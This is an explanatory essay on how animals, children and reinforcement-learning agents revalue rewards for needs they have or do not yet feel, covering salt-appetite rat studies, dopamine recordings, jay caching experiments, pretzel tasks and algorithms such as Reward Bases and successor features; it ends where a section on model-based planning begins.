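Rats are much more familiar with thirst than with salt deficiency, but they can be surprisingly bad at taking it into account. Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices, so the rats had to rely on what they already knew. The thirsty rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain.

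Other rats had first received sugar water and pellets with no lever or chain in the chamber. Rats that received them while thirsty later pressed the lever far more than they pulled the chain, while those that received them while hungry showed no preference. Balleine and Dickinson call this incentive learning, meaning that a rat has to consume a food or drink in a given state to find out how good it is in that state.

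The rats that failed had learned that the lever produced sugar water, and they could presumably feel that they were thirsty, but they hadn't learned the link between sugar water and thirst. Shipley and Colwill (1996) seemed to contradict this when their rats adjusted without having drunk sugar water while thirsty, but the sugar water in that study was weaker. Dickinson and Balleine got the same result with a weak solution, and suggest that this was because it tasted similar to plain water, which the rats had drunk when thirsty all their lives.

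An older maze experiment shows the same failure. Dayan and Berridge describe how Thistlethwaite (1952) trained thirsty rats to run to water and then tested them when they were hungry. The rats kept running to the water and ignored a place with food until they had eaten there while hungry.

The most informative result is a detail of Balleine's first study, in 1992. To get food, a rat had to press a lever, walk to a food tray and push open a flap. Rats that had trained hungry and were now full still pressed the lever eagerly but seldom opened the flap. Rats that had trained full and were now hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often. None of them had eaten the food in their new state during training. Within the same minute, a rat was therefore acting on its old state at the lever and its present state at the flap.

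Both are instrumental actions, so the difference between Pavlovian and instrumental learning can't fully explain why the salt rats succeeded and the thirsty rats failed.

### How might the salt rats have done it?

Berridge's explanation is that the brain computes the pull of a cue afresh each time the animal meets it, by combining what it has learned with the current state of the body. Robinson and Berridge express this with the formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. In simplified notation it is

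Ṽ(x) = r + log κ + γV(x′)

where r is the learned reward, V(x′) is the learned value of what comes next, and κ is that model's factor for the body's condition. When κ is 1, log κ is 0 and the learned value stands.

The logarithm is essential here because adding log κ to the learned reward can make a negative value positive, provided κ is large enough. Multiplying the reward by κ would instead turn a −9 into a −45 when κ is 5, making the lever five times as repulsive.

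But the formula doesn't specify which cues κ should apply to. If salt need added the same amount to everything, the sugar lever and the control lever would have become more attractive too. The brain must apply the change only to the lever that predicts salt, which requires information about what each lever predicts, and a stored value of −9 doesn't contain that information.

Dayan and Berridge therefore concluded that Pavlovian learning can be model-based, meaning that the animal predicts the outcome itself as well as its value. They admit that ordinary planning wouldn't have been enough, because a planner has to look up what the outcome was worth, and the rats remembered strong salt only as unpleasant. The simplest solution they consider is Pavlov's own idea of stimulus substitution, in which a cue comes to trigger some of the same brain activity as the thing it predicts. The lever would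 evoke something of the taste of salt, and the body's need for salt would affect this evoked taste much as it affects the taste of real salt.

A mechanism like this could be quite primitive. Dayan and Berridge cite an experiment by Wirsig and Grill (1982) in which rats without a neocortex, the outer layer of the brain most associated with flexible thought, still adjusted to a new salt appetite. Byrnes doubts the comparison is fair because, as he reads the study, it never tested whether those rats would seek salt from memory alone.

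Dayan and Berridge suggest that instrumental planning relies on remembered values, so the thirsty rats have to taste the drink again to update them. They also mention a rival idea from Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in which the failing rats do work out the drink's correct new value but are unsure of it because the situation is new. Instead of using that value, they follow an old habit, which takes no account of the new situation, until tasting the drink resolves their uncertainty.

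Dayan and Berridge wrote in 2014 that nobody had a complete algorithm for Pavlovian revaluation. Millidge and colleagues have since proposed the Reward Bases model, which is one way to produce such revaluation.

### Byrnes's innate circuits

In 2024 Byrnes proposed an explanation for both the success and the failure. He divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch, which includes the cortex, and a part in the hypothalamus and brainstem whose circuits are largely fixed by genes. The learning part sends the fixed part many predictions about specific bodily events, such as salt on the tongue or nausea. It also sends a general estimate of how well things are going, similar to a value in reinforcement learning.

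The fixed circuits compare the bodily predictions with the body's needs. On this account, one of them makes whatever the animal is thinking of doing attractive if the body is short of salt and a salty taste is about to arrive. The lever triggers the prediction that salt is coming both before and after the injection. Only the fixed circuit's response to that prediction changes, so the rat doesn't have to learn anything new.

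To explain the thirsty rats, Byrnes also proposes that bodily predictions fade within seconds, or with a few intervening steps, while the general estimate reaches much further ahead. A rat at the sugar-water lever still has to walk to the tray and open it, so on this account only the general estimate can motivate it to press the lever. That estimate reflects the value of sugar water in thirst only after the rat has learned it from experience.

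Byrnes published an earlier explanation in 2020 but has since withdrawn it, saying it contained many mistakes. It covered only the salt experiment, so it did not need to explain why rats sometimes fail. It already proposed a fixed circuit that responds to a learned signal for salt, and his favourite guess was that the amygdala learns to recognise the brain activity that comes before a salty taste. But it first described the thought of salt as rewarding, which would give a rat a reason to sit and daydream about salt. After readers objected, he tied the reward to increases in the expectation of salt, with a matching penalty for giving up the idea. He also thought at first that pressing the lever gave the rats the salt, but Berridge corrected him.

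### Does delay make the difference?

Byrnes's account makes the strongest prediction about delay, that revaluation without a new taste should work for outcomes that are about to happen and fail for outcomes even a short walk away. Robinson and Berridge emphasize the presence of a distinct cue, and their formula does not limit the delay to seconds. Dayan and Berridge leave open whether the mechanism works only when cue and outcome are directly paired or also when there is a gap between them.

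The flap result is what Byrnes would expect, since opening the flap comes just before eating and pressing the lever comes several seconds earlier. The smell of food near the flap could also explain it. Balleine and colleagues tested the pattern more deliberately in 1995 and found that experience in the new state only slightly affected actions very close to the outcome, but had a larger effect on actions further from it. Dayan and Berridge report a similar gradient for cues. When an outcome changes in value, animals immediately adjust their response to a cue that directly predicts it, but adjust less to a cue that only predicts another cue.

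An experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas (1983) is a weaker counterexample than it first appears. Rats pressed a lever to get access to a drink, then had to walk over to reach it. Once they were short of salt, they pressed more, without tasting the drink again. For some rats, the lever had opened a door to salt water while a door to plain water opened by itself. For others, the reverse was true. When the researchers gave the rats a salt appetite and sealed both doors, the two groups pressed equally often, even though only one had used the lever to reach salt water.

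If the rats had been pressing to get salt, those whose lever had only ever opened the water door should have pressed less. Byrnes suggests that the chamber itself had become a cue for salt, and that being there made the rats generally eager, so they pressed the lever because it was an obvious thing to act on. Extra lever pressing in a new state is therefore poor evidence that an animal has worked out how to satisfy its need.

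Dickinson has also told a story about himself that fits the pattern. On holiday in Sicily he ate watermelon, later drank too much wine, and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for more watermelon. He felt fine until he saw the stalls, when he began to feel queasy, and he gagged when he took a bite. After that bite, even the distant thought of watermelon would probably have made Dickinson queasy. Byrnes has admitted that this is awkward for his theory, because it means some bodily predictions must reach further than a few seconds ahead. In January 2026 he wrote that he had oversimplified, at least for humans.

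The theory is similarly loose about the salt lever. The rats approached it as soon as it appeared, eight seconds before the salt would have come, and the walk to the tray probably takes no longer than that. Byrnes answers that the lever looks and sounds the same the whole time, so the rat responds throughout as if the salt were imminent. This is plausible, but it means that an unbroken cue can extend the range, and that the walk may matter more because it changes what the rat perceives than because it takes time.

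A cleaner test would repeat the salt experiment with a silent gap of several seconds between the lever's withdrawal and the squirt. Gaps weaken Pavlovian learning in general, so the sugar lever would need the same gap for comparison. If rats newly in need of salt were still drawn to the salt lever, that would be strong evidence against Byrnes's short range. If they weren't, but still went to the sugar lever, that would support the theory, because it could easily have failed this test.

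The timing evidence so far favours some kind of short-range mechanism, but not necessarily the one Byrnes proposes, because Dayan and Berridge's stimulus substitution could have the same limit.

### Dopamine and present need

Dopamine is a chemical messenger, and brief bursts of it in the nucleus accumbens behave much like the prediction error in temporal-difference learning. Recordings of these bursts can therefore show whether the brain's response to a reward or its cue has changed with the animal's needs.

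The answer is clearly yes for the reward itself. In *Flexible value coding in the mesolimbic dopamine system*, Ozawa, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025) made the same mice short of water, then salt, then water again, and gave them single drops of water or strong salt water. When the mice were thirsty, water raised dopamine activity, while salt water raised it briefly and then pushed it below its resting level. The pattern reversed when the mice needed salt, and reversed again when they were thirsty again. However, the mice had several days' practice in each state before the recordings, which measured the response to drinking rather than to a cue.

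The dopamine response also changes as the need is met. In *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch*, Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues (2026) squirted salt water into the mouths of rats that were short of salt. Once the rats had received enough to replace what they would typically have lost, the dopamine response dropped sharply, and just afterwards they stopped treating the salt as attractive.

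Cone, Fortin and colleagues (2016) found that the dopamine response to salt itself changed as soon as rats were short of it, without prior experience. A cue for salt, however, produced a dopamine response only after the rats had extensive experience of salt as something good, and then only when they needed salt.

This is hard to reconcile with the salt experiment, in which the lever became attractive without any such experience. Robinson and Berridge examined the brains of a separate group of rats for Fos, a protein that marks recently active neurons. Salt need and the lever together raised Fos more than fourfold in the region where many dopamine neurons lie, and Dayan and Berridge thought this hinted that the lever might release a surge of dopamine. Cone and colleagues' more direct measurements suggest that it might not, at least at first. Perhaps something other than a dopamine burst first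 draws the rat to the lever. Consistent with this, Verharen and colleagues found that blocking dopamine in the nucleus accumbens left salt appetite unchanged, though they measured drinking rather than approach to a cue.

With food, the response to a cue does change at once. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, fed rats until they were full and found that a cue for food then triggered less dopamine release, even though the rats had not encountered the cue and the food together since becoming full. In *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues found that dopamine fell for one of two rewards when rats had filled up on it, and rose for sugar water after a meal of ordinary food. But every rat has been full before, so a learner with separate stored values for hunger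 and fullness would show the same changes. These results therefore can't replace the evidence from an entirely new need.

### After the need arises

An animal can therefore want something it has only known as unpleasant, once it is in a state that makes the thing good. These experiments show revaluation, and none of them is evidence of anticipation. Before the injection, the salt rats pressed themselves against the far wall, even though they may already have had everything they needed to want the lever, including the knowledge that it predicted salt and perhaps an inborn liking for salt in times of shortage.

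To show anticipation, a rat would have to learn that an evening injection makes it crave salt the next day, and then secure some for the morning while salt still disgusted it. Robinson and Berridge's rats never had the opportunity to do this, but birds that store food have something like this opportunity in the wild.

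## Can animals and children provide for a need they do not feel?

People who pack a lunch right after breakfast are preparing for hunger they don't yet feel. The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, proposed by the psychologist Doris Bischof-Köhler in 1985, holds that nonhuman animals cannot anticipate a future event and prepare for it when the preparation serves a need they don't currently have (Zentall, 2025, *Episodic memory in animals?*).

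Migration and hibernation don't refute it. Yong (2008) explains in *Bird-brained jays can plan for the future* that birds that fly south are most likely reacting to present signs of the changing season and need no idea of winter.

In a fair test, the animal's present state must favour the wrong choice, and the animal must have had no chance to learn the right one through reward. If a bird has hidden worms in a certain tray five times and enjoyed them the next day each time, it may hide them there a sixth time only because doing so was rewarded before.

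Zentall counts apes and ravens that keep tools for later as evidence against the hypothesis. These experiments may show planning, but they don't involve a change of need, since an ape that saves a tool for getting food can want the food the whole time. The same is true of the experiments in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020), in which each crow saw a baited apparatus, chose among five objects five minutes later, and got access to the apparatus ten minutes after that.

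### Breakfast for scrub-jays

California scrub-jays, members of the crow family, hide food to eat later. In 2007 Caroline Raby and colleagues at Cambridge repeatedly kept eight of them without food overnight, then shut each bird in one of two rooms for two hours in the morning. One room always contained breakfast and the other never did. In the evenings the jays got powdered pine nuts, which they couldn't store. After each bird had spent three mornings in each room, the researchers unexpectedly gave the jays whole nuts in the evening, with trays of sand in both rooms to bury them in. On average the birds buried 16.3 nuts in the room without breakfast and 5.4 in the other.

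The jays might have stored food in the room without breakfast only because they associated that room with hunger. So Raby's team ran a second experiment in which breakfast was always peanuts in one room and dog kibble in the other. The jays stored more kibble in the peanut room and more peanuts in the kibble room.

Reward can't have taught the jays this, because they stored food only once and had never recovered any from those rooms. The experiment meets the other condition less well. The jays had been able to eat all day, so they weren't feeling the morning's hunger, but a full stomach gives a jay no reason to prefer the breakfast room, which was the wrong choice.

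The result has also been hard to repeat. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, a 2025 review, reports that Martin and colleagues did not find it in Canada jays, another species that stores food. Their study had only six birds, which may have been too few.

### Storing an unwanted food

A jay that has eaten its fill of one food loses interest in it but will still eat others, an effect called specific satiety. Correia and colleagues (2007) used this effect in scrub-jays, and Cheke and Clayton (2012) in Eurasian jays, to test whether the birds store food for a future appetite that differs from their present one. They let a bird eat its fill of one food, then offered it that food and another to store. Before the bird recovered its stores, they let it eat its fill of the second food, so that it would now want the first. Both teams reported that jays stored the food they would want later, despite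 having little desire for it at the time.

However, these jays had several rounds of storing and recovering food, and *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) describes how they could have learned from those rounds. When a jay recovers a food it now wants, it may remember storing it. The pleasure of finding the food then reinforces the remembered act, so the jay stores more of that food next time. This requires a good memory of what it hid, where and when, but no thought of the future.

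Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis, two psychologists who doubt that animals have foresight, objected to the data, pointing out that Correia's jays did not prefer to store the food that would become more desirable. The experiment could still find an effect because Correia compared separate groups of birds. One group can store more of a food than another group does without storing more of it than of the other food.

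Reviewers disagree about how much these studies prove. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* (2024) calls the two satiety studies clear evidence against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, and adds that squirrel monkeys have passed a test of providing for a later need that rats and rhesus macaques failed. Boeckle and colleagues wrote in 2020 that there was still no consensus on whether animals plan for specific future events. The colleagues included both Suddendorf and Nicola Clayton, and Clayton co-authored all the jay studies above except the one on Canada jays. I think the doubters have the better case on the jays. The breakfast experiment rules out learning from reward, but the birds had no current appetite that conflicted with their future need. The satiety experiments included that conflict, but the birds could have learned from reward.

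### Planning or spreading food around?

The breakfast result has another possible explanation. Sara Shettleworth, who studies animal cognition, suggested that jays tend to store a food in places where they haven't come across it before. This is called the compensatory caching hypothesis. Spreading each kind of food widely would help protect a bird's stores against thieves that take only one kind. American crows do something similar when they carry walnuts up to two kilometres from the tree before hiding them. Together with learning at recovery, compensatory caching can account for all the published jay results.

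Amodio and colleagues devised a schedule on which a planner and a compensator would store food in different places. Eurasian jays visited three rooms in rotation for nine mornings. In the simpler of two experiments, food was there every other day. For a bird that found food on the first day, the schedule looked like this:

| Room | Days visited | Food there? | Next visit, if the pattern holds |
|---|---|---|---|
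| A | 1, 4, 7 | yes, no, yes | Day 10, no food |
| B | 2, 5, 8 | no, yes, no | Day 11, food |
| C | 3, 6, 9 | yes, no, yes | Day 12, no food |

On the afternoon of day nine, the bird could store nuts in all three rooms. Room B had been empty most often, so a compensator should favour it. A planner should avoid B, which was due to have food, and store nuts in A for the next morning, and perhaps in C.

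The jays did neither. One bird on this schedule, Quito, stored nine nuts in A, eight in B and eight in C. When the researchers compared statistical models of the six birds' choices, the model in which the room made no difference had a probability of 0.72, compared with 0.16 for compensation and 0.002 for planning. In the other experiment, which used two kinds of food instead of food and no food, the no-difference model had a probability of 0.997.

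This result is only weak evidence against planning, because the test was not very sensitive. Each bird had a single chance to store food, and in the two-food experiment one bird stored nothing and another stored a single nut. Visits lasted fifteen minutes, compared with two hours in Raby's study, and the birds had gone without their usual food for only about an hour and a half beforehand. A jay that faces an empty bowl for fifteen minutes and then returns to a full one has little need to store food. Amodio and colleagues conclude only that very large effects of either kind are unlikely in their set-up.

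### A simulated jay with no idea of tomorrow

Two of the same researchers then asked whether a bird needs a forecast at all. *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* (Brea, Clayton and Gerstner, 2023) simulates jays that keep a number w, between 0 and 1, for each combination of food and place. The higher w is, the more readily the bird stores that food there. Present hunger also affects how much it stores, but the bird never predicts what will happen next.

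Two rules change w. While the bird is at a place and hungry for a food, w for that food and place creeps up towards 1. After t minutes of hunger it becomes

1 − (1 − w) e^(−t/τ)

where τ sets the speed. The other rule applies when the bird looks for food it has stored. If the food has gone or rotted, w falls. If it is fresh, w rises by k p (1 − w), where k is a learning rate and p is how keen the bird is to eat that food at that moment.

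The hunger rule alone can account for the result of Raby's breakfast experiment. Suppose w starts at 0.2 in both rooms and τ is 300 minutes, within the range the researchers allowed. Three hungry mornings of two hours each raise w to 0.76 in the room without breakfast. In the other room the bird eats, and w stays near 0.2. That evening the bird stores more food where w is higher, although it is no longer hungry. The model also accounts for the result with peanuts and kibble, because it tracks hunger for each food separately. A jay full of peanuts can still be hungry for kibble, so w for kibble rises in the peanut room.

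The recovery rule accounts for the satiety experiments. Suppose a jay is full of peanuts when it stores peanuts and kibble, and full of kibble when it digs them up. When it digs them up, it wants peanuts (p = 0.8) but has little interest in kibble (p = 0.1). If k is 0.5 and w starts at 0.2 for both foods, finding a peanut raises w to 0.52, while finding kibble raises it only to 0.24. In the next round of storing, this difference can outweigh the bird's current distaste for peanuts.

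The same arithmetic may explain why the Eurasian jays showed so little. With fifteen-minute visits, w reaches 0.28 in a room that was empty twice and 0.24 in one that was empty once. Testing six birds once each would probably not reveal such a small difference, even if they were hungry enough for the rule to apply.

Brea and colleagues fitted the model to 28 published experiments, 11 of them on planning. When the simulations used as many birds as the real experiments, only about half reproduced the original pattern of significant and non-significant results. With ten times as many birds, the model reproduced the results of 85 to 90% of the main statistical tests. Brea and colleagues suggest that the Canada jay study may also have failed because it used too few birds. A rival model, in which the bird replays remembered sequences of events to predict what will happen, fitted no better.

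The fit is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had to tune the model separately for each experiment. A single set of parameter values for all 28 couldn't capture how much the results varied. They also tried only one way of modelling planning. Real jays may still forecast their needs, but the experimental results can be explained without assuming that they do.

The simulated jay provides for a hunger it doesn't feel. It relies on a value it learned when it was hungry, so a preference it does not currently hold affects its choice without the bird predicting that preference. This works as long as tomorrow's needs arise in the same places as before. If breakfast were going to be served in the empty room tomorrow for the first time, the bird would still store its nuts there.

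### Children, pretzels and thirst

The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis assumes that humans, unlike other animals, can provide for a need they do not currently feel. In a task similar to the scrub-jays', four- and five-year-olds do bring food to a room that has none. But they do badly if they have a strong need when they choose.

Cristina Atance and Andrew Meltzoff gave preschool children salty pretzels during a story, which made them thirsty. They asked some whether they would like pretzels or water now, and others which they would like tomorrow. Both groups overwhelmingly chose water. Children who had heard the story without pretzels chose pretzels for both times. Caitlin Mahy later found that thirsty children went back to choosing pretzels for tomorrow after a drink of water, so they hadn't just had enough of pretzels.

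Older people seemed to do no better. *"These pretzels are making me thirsty" so I'll have water tomorrow* (Mazachowsky, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which Kramer and colleagues (2017) offered 30 pretzels each to 56 children and 33 adults. Only 17% of the nine-year-olds, 31% of the twelve-year-olds and 21% of the adults then chose pretzels for the next day, compared with 66% of 32 other adults who were asked after a lecture and hadn't eaten any pretzels.

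But that test took place in a lecture hall, and nobody had assigned people to the two groups at random. Mazachowsky and colleagues randomly assigned 198 students. Pretzels were the choice for tomorrow of 20% of those who had eaten pretzels and 21% of those who hadn't. In lecture halls the figure was 32%, about half of what Kramer's group had found. Most of these students apparently just preferred water.

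Students who mentioned thirst when explaining their choice were still more likely to have chosen water. Only 5% of them had picked pretzels, compared with 42% of the rest. Mazachowsky and colleagues take this as a sign that present thirst drove the choice, but a student who is thirsty at three o'clock most days is right to expect to be thirsty at three tomorrow. Randomly assigning students to eat pretzels avoids that problem, and it showed no effect on their choices, but the test was weak. The pretzels made students drink only about an ounce more water, and 79% of the comparison group already chose water, which left little room for thirst to raise that figure.

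Unlike the Amsterdam snack study, the pretzel task also doesn't measure what people want the next day. Choosing water is a mistake only if the person would have preferred pretzels then. That is a reasonable guess for the preschoolers, given what the children who weren't thirsty chose, but not for the students.

Even the preschoolers' error may not come from their own thirst. Martin-Ordas and Atance (2021), in *What will you want tomorrow?*, tested 144 children aged three to five without making them thirsty. Instead, the experimenter told some of them that she had just eaten a bag of salty crisps and was very thirsty, and that she liked crisps more than water. When asked what she would want tomorrow, only 36 to 38% in each age group said crisps, compared with 54 to 76% when she hadn't mentioned being thirsty. Of the 12 adults asked the same question about the thirsty experimenter, 11 said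 crisps.

These children were not thirsty, so they could not have been projecting their own thirst. Many of them seem not to have considered that thirst passes. A child's own thirst probably makes the problem worse. In an earlier experiment that Martin-Ordas and Atance describe, thirsty children aged three to seven predicted a thirsty experimenter's wishes for tomorrow better than their own, though neither prediction was reliably better than chance.

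Martin-Ordas and Atance think preschoolers probably know that people drink something in the course of a day but don't use this knowledge when they answer. They suggest telling the children that the experimenter will have a drink before tomorrow. Thirsty children choosing for themselves could likewise be reminded that they will have a drink before then. If they then chose pretzels, the problem would be that, without a reminder, they don't think of a drink they know they will have.

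## Which learning algorithms can compute values for needs the agent does not have?

Brea and colleagues' simulated jay stores food for future hunger even when it isn't hungry, but only because it has been hungry in the same room before. A more flexible learner could compute the value of any option under any need.

An agent can't use an ordinary value estimate to compute values for needs it doesn't have, because temporal-difference learning adds different rewards into one total before storing it, and no later calculation can separate them. Suppose an animal has stored a value of 6 for turning left in a maze. The 6 might stand for food, water, or 3 units of each. If the animal becomes thirsty, so that water counts double and food counts the same as before, the correct new value is 6 if the reward was all food, 12 if it was all water, and 9 if it was half and half. The stored number is 6 in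 every case, so the animal can't work out from it which new value is correct.

Every solution stores some of the information that this total leaves out. The solutions differ in how much they store and how much they must still calculate when the agent makes a choice.

### A separate value for each kind of reward

The Reward Bases model, which Millidge and colleagues proposed to explain how the brain adjusts to hunger and thirst, keeps the totals apart. It treats the reward in any situation as a weighted sum of several kinds of reward:

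r(x) = Σ mᵢ rᵢ(x)

Here rᵢ(x) is the amount of reward of kind i, such as food or water, in situation x. The drive weight mᵢ is how much that kind counts in the animal's present internal state. The learner keeps a separate value Vᵢ for each kind, and updates it by temporal-difference learning as if there were no other kind of reward:

δᵢ = rᵢ(x) + γVᵢ(x′) − Vᵢ(x)

Vᵢ(x) ← Vᵢ(x) + ηδᵢ

The prediction error for kind i is δᵢ, and the learning rate η sets how much of that error each update corrects. The drive weights don't appear in either line, so a full animal learns as much about food as a hungry one.

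To get the overall value, we substitute the weighted sum into the definition of value:

V(x) = E[ Σ mᵢrᵢ(x) + γ Σ mᵢrᵢ(x′) + γ² Σ mᵢrᵢ(x″) + … ]

= Σ mᵢ E[ rᵢ(x) + γrᵢ(x′) + γ²rᵢ(x″) + … ]

= Σ mᵢVᵢ(x)

The second line groups the terms by kind of reward instead of by time. This works because the weights are constant, so it would fail if the agent's needs changed along the way. The part in brackets is the definition of Vᵢ.

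The shopper's choice between stew and salad fits this scheme. Suppose stew scores 9 for fillingness and 1 for freshness, while salad scores 1 and 3. Freshness and the effort of shopping always have a weight of 1, but fillingness has a weight of 1 when she is hungry and 0 when she is full. As before, stew is worth 10 and salad 4 when she is hungry, and stew is worth 1 and salad 3 when she is full. Dinner comes two steps after shopping, so she multiplies its rewards by 0.9 twice.

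| | Filling | Freshness | Effort | Total if hungry at dinner | Total if full at dinner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop for stew | 7.29 | 0.81 | −1 | 7.10 | −0.19 |
| Shop for salad | 0.81 | 2.43 | −1 | 2.24 | 1.43 |

Changing one weight from 0 to 1 switches the choice from salad to stew, and none of the stored values has to change.

The Reward Bases model always uses current needs as weights, but the arithmetic also works with future ones. If the shopper used the weight she expects to have at dinner, she would get 7.10 for the stew even though she finds it unappetising now. The same stored values can be used for both revaluation and anticipation, as long as something supplies the right weight.

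The agent also has to apply the drive weights when it chooses. Millidge and colleagues compare their model with an older one that multiplies each reward by its drive weight before learning from it, then adds up the resulting values without weighting them. The two models behave identically while needs are constant, but when needs change, an agent using the older model has to experience the rewards again because its stored values already include the old weights.

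Animals may not learn equally well about everything. Millidge and colleagues cite a study in which fish that first met a stimulus when hungry later chose it over an equally palatable one that they had first met when full. To allow for such results, they also describe a version in which the drive weight scales the learning. The weight enters the update twice, so the speed of learning is proportional to its square. An animal with half the usual weight on food learns about food a quarter as fast, and one with a weight of zero learns nothing about it. This may save energy, but it keeps the animal from learning about rewards it doesn't currently want, which it would need to know about to provide for a different internal state.

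### Salt, juice and banana

Millidge and colleagues simulated the salt experiment with one value for salt and one for juice. During training, the salt lever predicts one unit of salt and salt has a drive weight of −1, so the lever is worth −1. After the injection, the weight becomes 0.5, so the lever is immediately worth 0.5. The simulation matches how much the rats approached the lever before and after the injection.

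However, Millidge and colleagues chose the 0.5 because it reproduced the data. The model shows how the rats' behaviour could reverse without new learning, but it doesn't predict how strong the new attraction should be. It also assumes that rats have a built-in value for salt, separate from other rewards.

Balleine and Dickinson's thirsty rats are harder to explain. Under the basic model, rats that trained while hungry should press for sugar water as soon as they become thirsty, but they didn't. The version in which need scales learning can explain this failure, because hungry rats would have learned little about water. But it can't explain why drinking sugar water while thirsty, with no lever in the chamber, made the rats press later. That experience doesn't change any value attached to the lever, and the model assumes that rats already know how well sugar water relieves thirst.

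The model also implies that different dopamine neurons should carry prediction errors for different kinds of reward. Millidge and colleagues found only one published experiment that could test this, in which Lak and colleagues recorded 19 dopamine neurons in one monkey while it looked at pictures that predicted various amounts of juice or banana. The monkey's two favourite rewards were the largest amounts of juice and banana. If all the neurons carried the same signal, those that responded strongly to the picture for one of these rewards should have responded strongly to the picture for the other, but the two responses were not correlated. In 7 of the 19 neurons, the response depended on the type of reward. None of 1,000 random reshufflings of the data produced that many. Most neurons seemed to carry a mixture of the juice and banana errors.

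The test is preliminary, as Millidge and colleagues say, because it uses data from nineteen neurons in one monkey. The data also bear on only half of the model. A brain could compute separate errors for juice and banana without weighting them by need, and the data can't rule this out because the monkey wanted both.

Newer recordings from mice support the weighting but not the separation. Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025), in *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, played mice one tone that signalled food and another that signalled water. Of 84 dopamine neurons in hungry mice, 72% responded to both tones, as did 62% of 69 neurons in thirsty mice. The response was larger to the tone for whichever reward the mouse lacked. Artificially activating hunger-promoting neurons in mice that had eaten increased the response to the food tone but not to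 the water tone.

Neurons that responded strongly to one tone also tended to respond strongly to the other, unlike in the monkey. If the brain keeps separate values for food and water, it may do so outside the dopamine neurons. Mamaligas and colleagues think the adjustment for need probably happens before the signals reach these neurons, because making the neurons more excitable would have strengthened both responses.

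### Recording where behaviour leads

The successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993, separates the agent's expected path from the rewards along it. For each pair of situations x and y, the learner stores M(x,y), the number of visits to y it expects after starting from x, with later visits discounted. It can learn these numbers by temporal-difference learning, counting visits instead of rewards. The value of x is then

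V(x) = Σ M(x,y) r(y)

where the sum runs over every situation y. Starting from the shop, the shopper expects 1 visit to the shop, 0.9 to the kitchen and 0.81 to the table. With rewards of −1, 0 and 10, shopping for stew is worth 7.1. If she will be full, the 10 becomes a 1 and the value becomes −0.19.

With the successor representation, the designer doesn't have to decide in advance which kinds of reward will matter, because the agent can attach any new reward to any situation. But it needs more memory than Reward Bases. Millidge and colleagues compared the two methods in a room of 36 squares with three kinds of object, and they performed about equally well. The successor representation needed 36 × 36 = 1,296 numbers, and Reward Bases needed 36 × 3 = 108. With 1,000 squares, the figures would be a million and 3,000.

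Successor features are a compromise in which the agent records the discounted amount of certain features it expects to meet, instead of its visits to every situation. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) showed in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* that if the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the value is the same weighted sum of the stored amounts. They give hunger and thirst as an example. Millidge and colleagues' V = Σ mᵢVᵢ, published eight years later, is mathematically the same result. Their main contribution is the proposal that dopamine neurons and the brain areas they project to carry out this calculation.

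*Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours* (Barreto, Hou and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a commute. One route is 4 units long and passes a café with coffee rated 3 and food rated 5. A commuter who has had breakfast and is running late might put weights of −1.5 on distance, 1 on coffee and 0 on food, which makes the route worth −3. On a hungry day the weight on food rises to 1, and the same route is worth 2. The commuter can work this out immediately only if they kept track of the food on days when it didn't matter to them.

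### Taking the needs as an input

A learner can also treat its needs as an input, by learning a single function V(x,m) that returns a value given the situation x and the drive weights m. The function is usually a neural network, since no table could hold every combination of the two.

Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Networks With Motivation*, trained networks to move around a grid with four rooms, one each for water, food, sleep and play. Each need grew while the agent was away from the matching room. The best plan in most runs was to rotate through all four rooms. Networks that received the needs as inputs learned to do this, but only one of 41 networks trained without this input did.

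Shuvaev and colleagues note that training requires the agent to sample many needs as well as many situations and actions. Millidge and colleagues object that a learner that takes its internal state as an input has to discover from experience how that state affects value, whereas Reward Bases has the relationship built in. The network also may not give sensible answers for needs outside its training. Shuvaev and colleagues trained one network with various limits on how strong a need could become, and it produced a new, slower rotation when they gave it a higher limit, but this was a modest extension of its training. If a network had only ever received negative weights for salt, its training would not have taught it how to respond to a positive one.

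Engineers can avoid some of this difficulty by choosing which reward weights the agent trains on. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, where an agent pursues several rewards at once, they commonly draw new weights at random for each practice run. One network then learns behaviour for the whole range of weights, and a user can change the weights afterwards without retraining it. *AMOR* (2025) uses this method to adjust a physical robot's movements, and *PCHC* (2026) uses it to control humanoids. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) applies it to trucks that have to trade off safety, time and energy.

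De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, show that an agent can score well on some of the field's usual measures of success while ignoring the weights. One standard score takes, for each set of weights, the best result the agent produced under any weights, so an agent that behaves in varied ways for unrelated reasons can do well on it. They propose checking directly whether raising the weight on an objective makes the agent achieve more of that objective.

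Behavioural foundation models use successor features and take weights as inputs. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how such a model first learns from interactions without reward. It learns a set of features, how much of each feature different behaviours lead to, and a policy (a rule for choosing actions) for each set of weights. When someone later specifies a reward, the model only has to find the weights that reproduce it, because it has already learned the matching policy.

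### Planning with a map

A model-based planner stores its map, including what each place contains, and calculates values only when it needs them. Given the weights for thirst, it searches for the best route for a thirsty animal, even if it has never taken that route or been thirsty.

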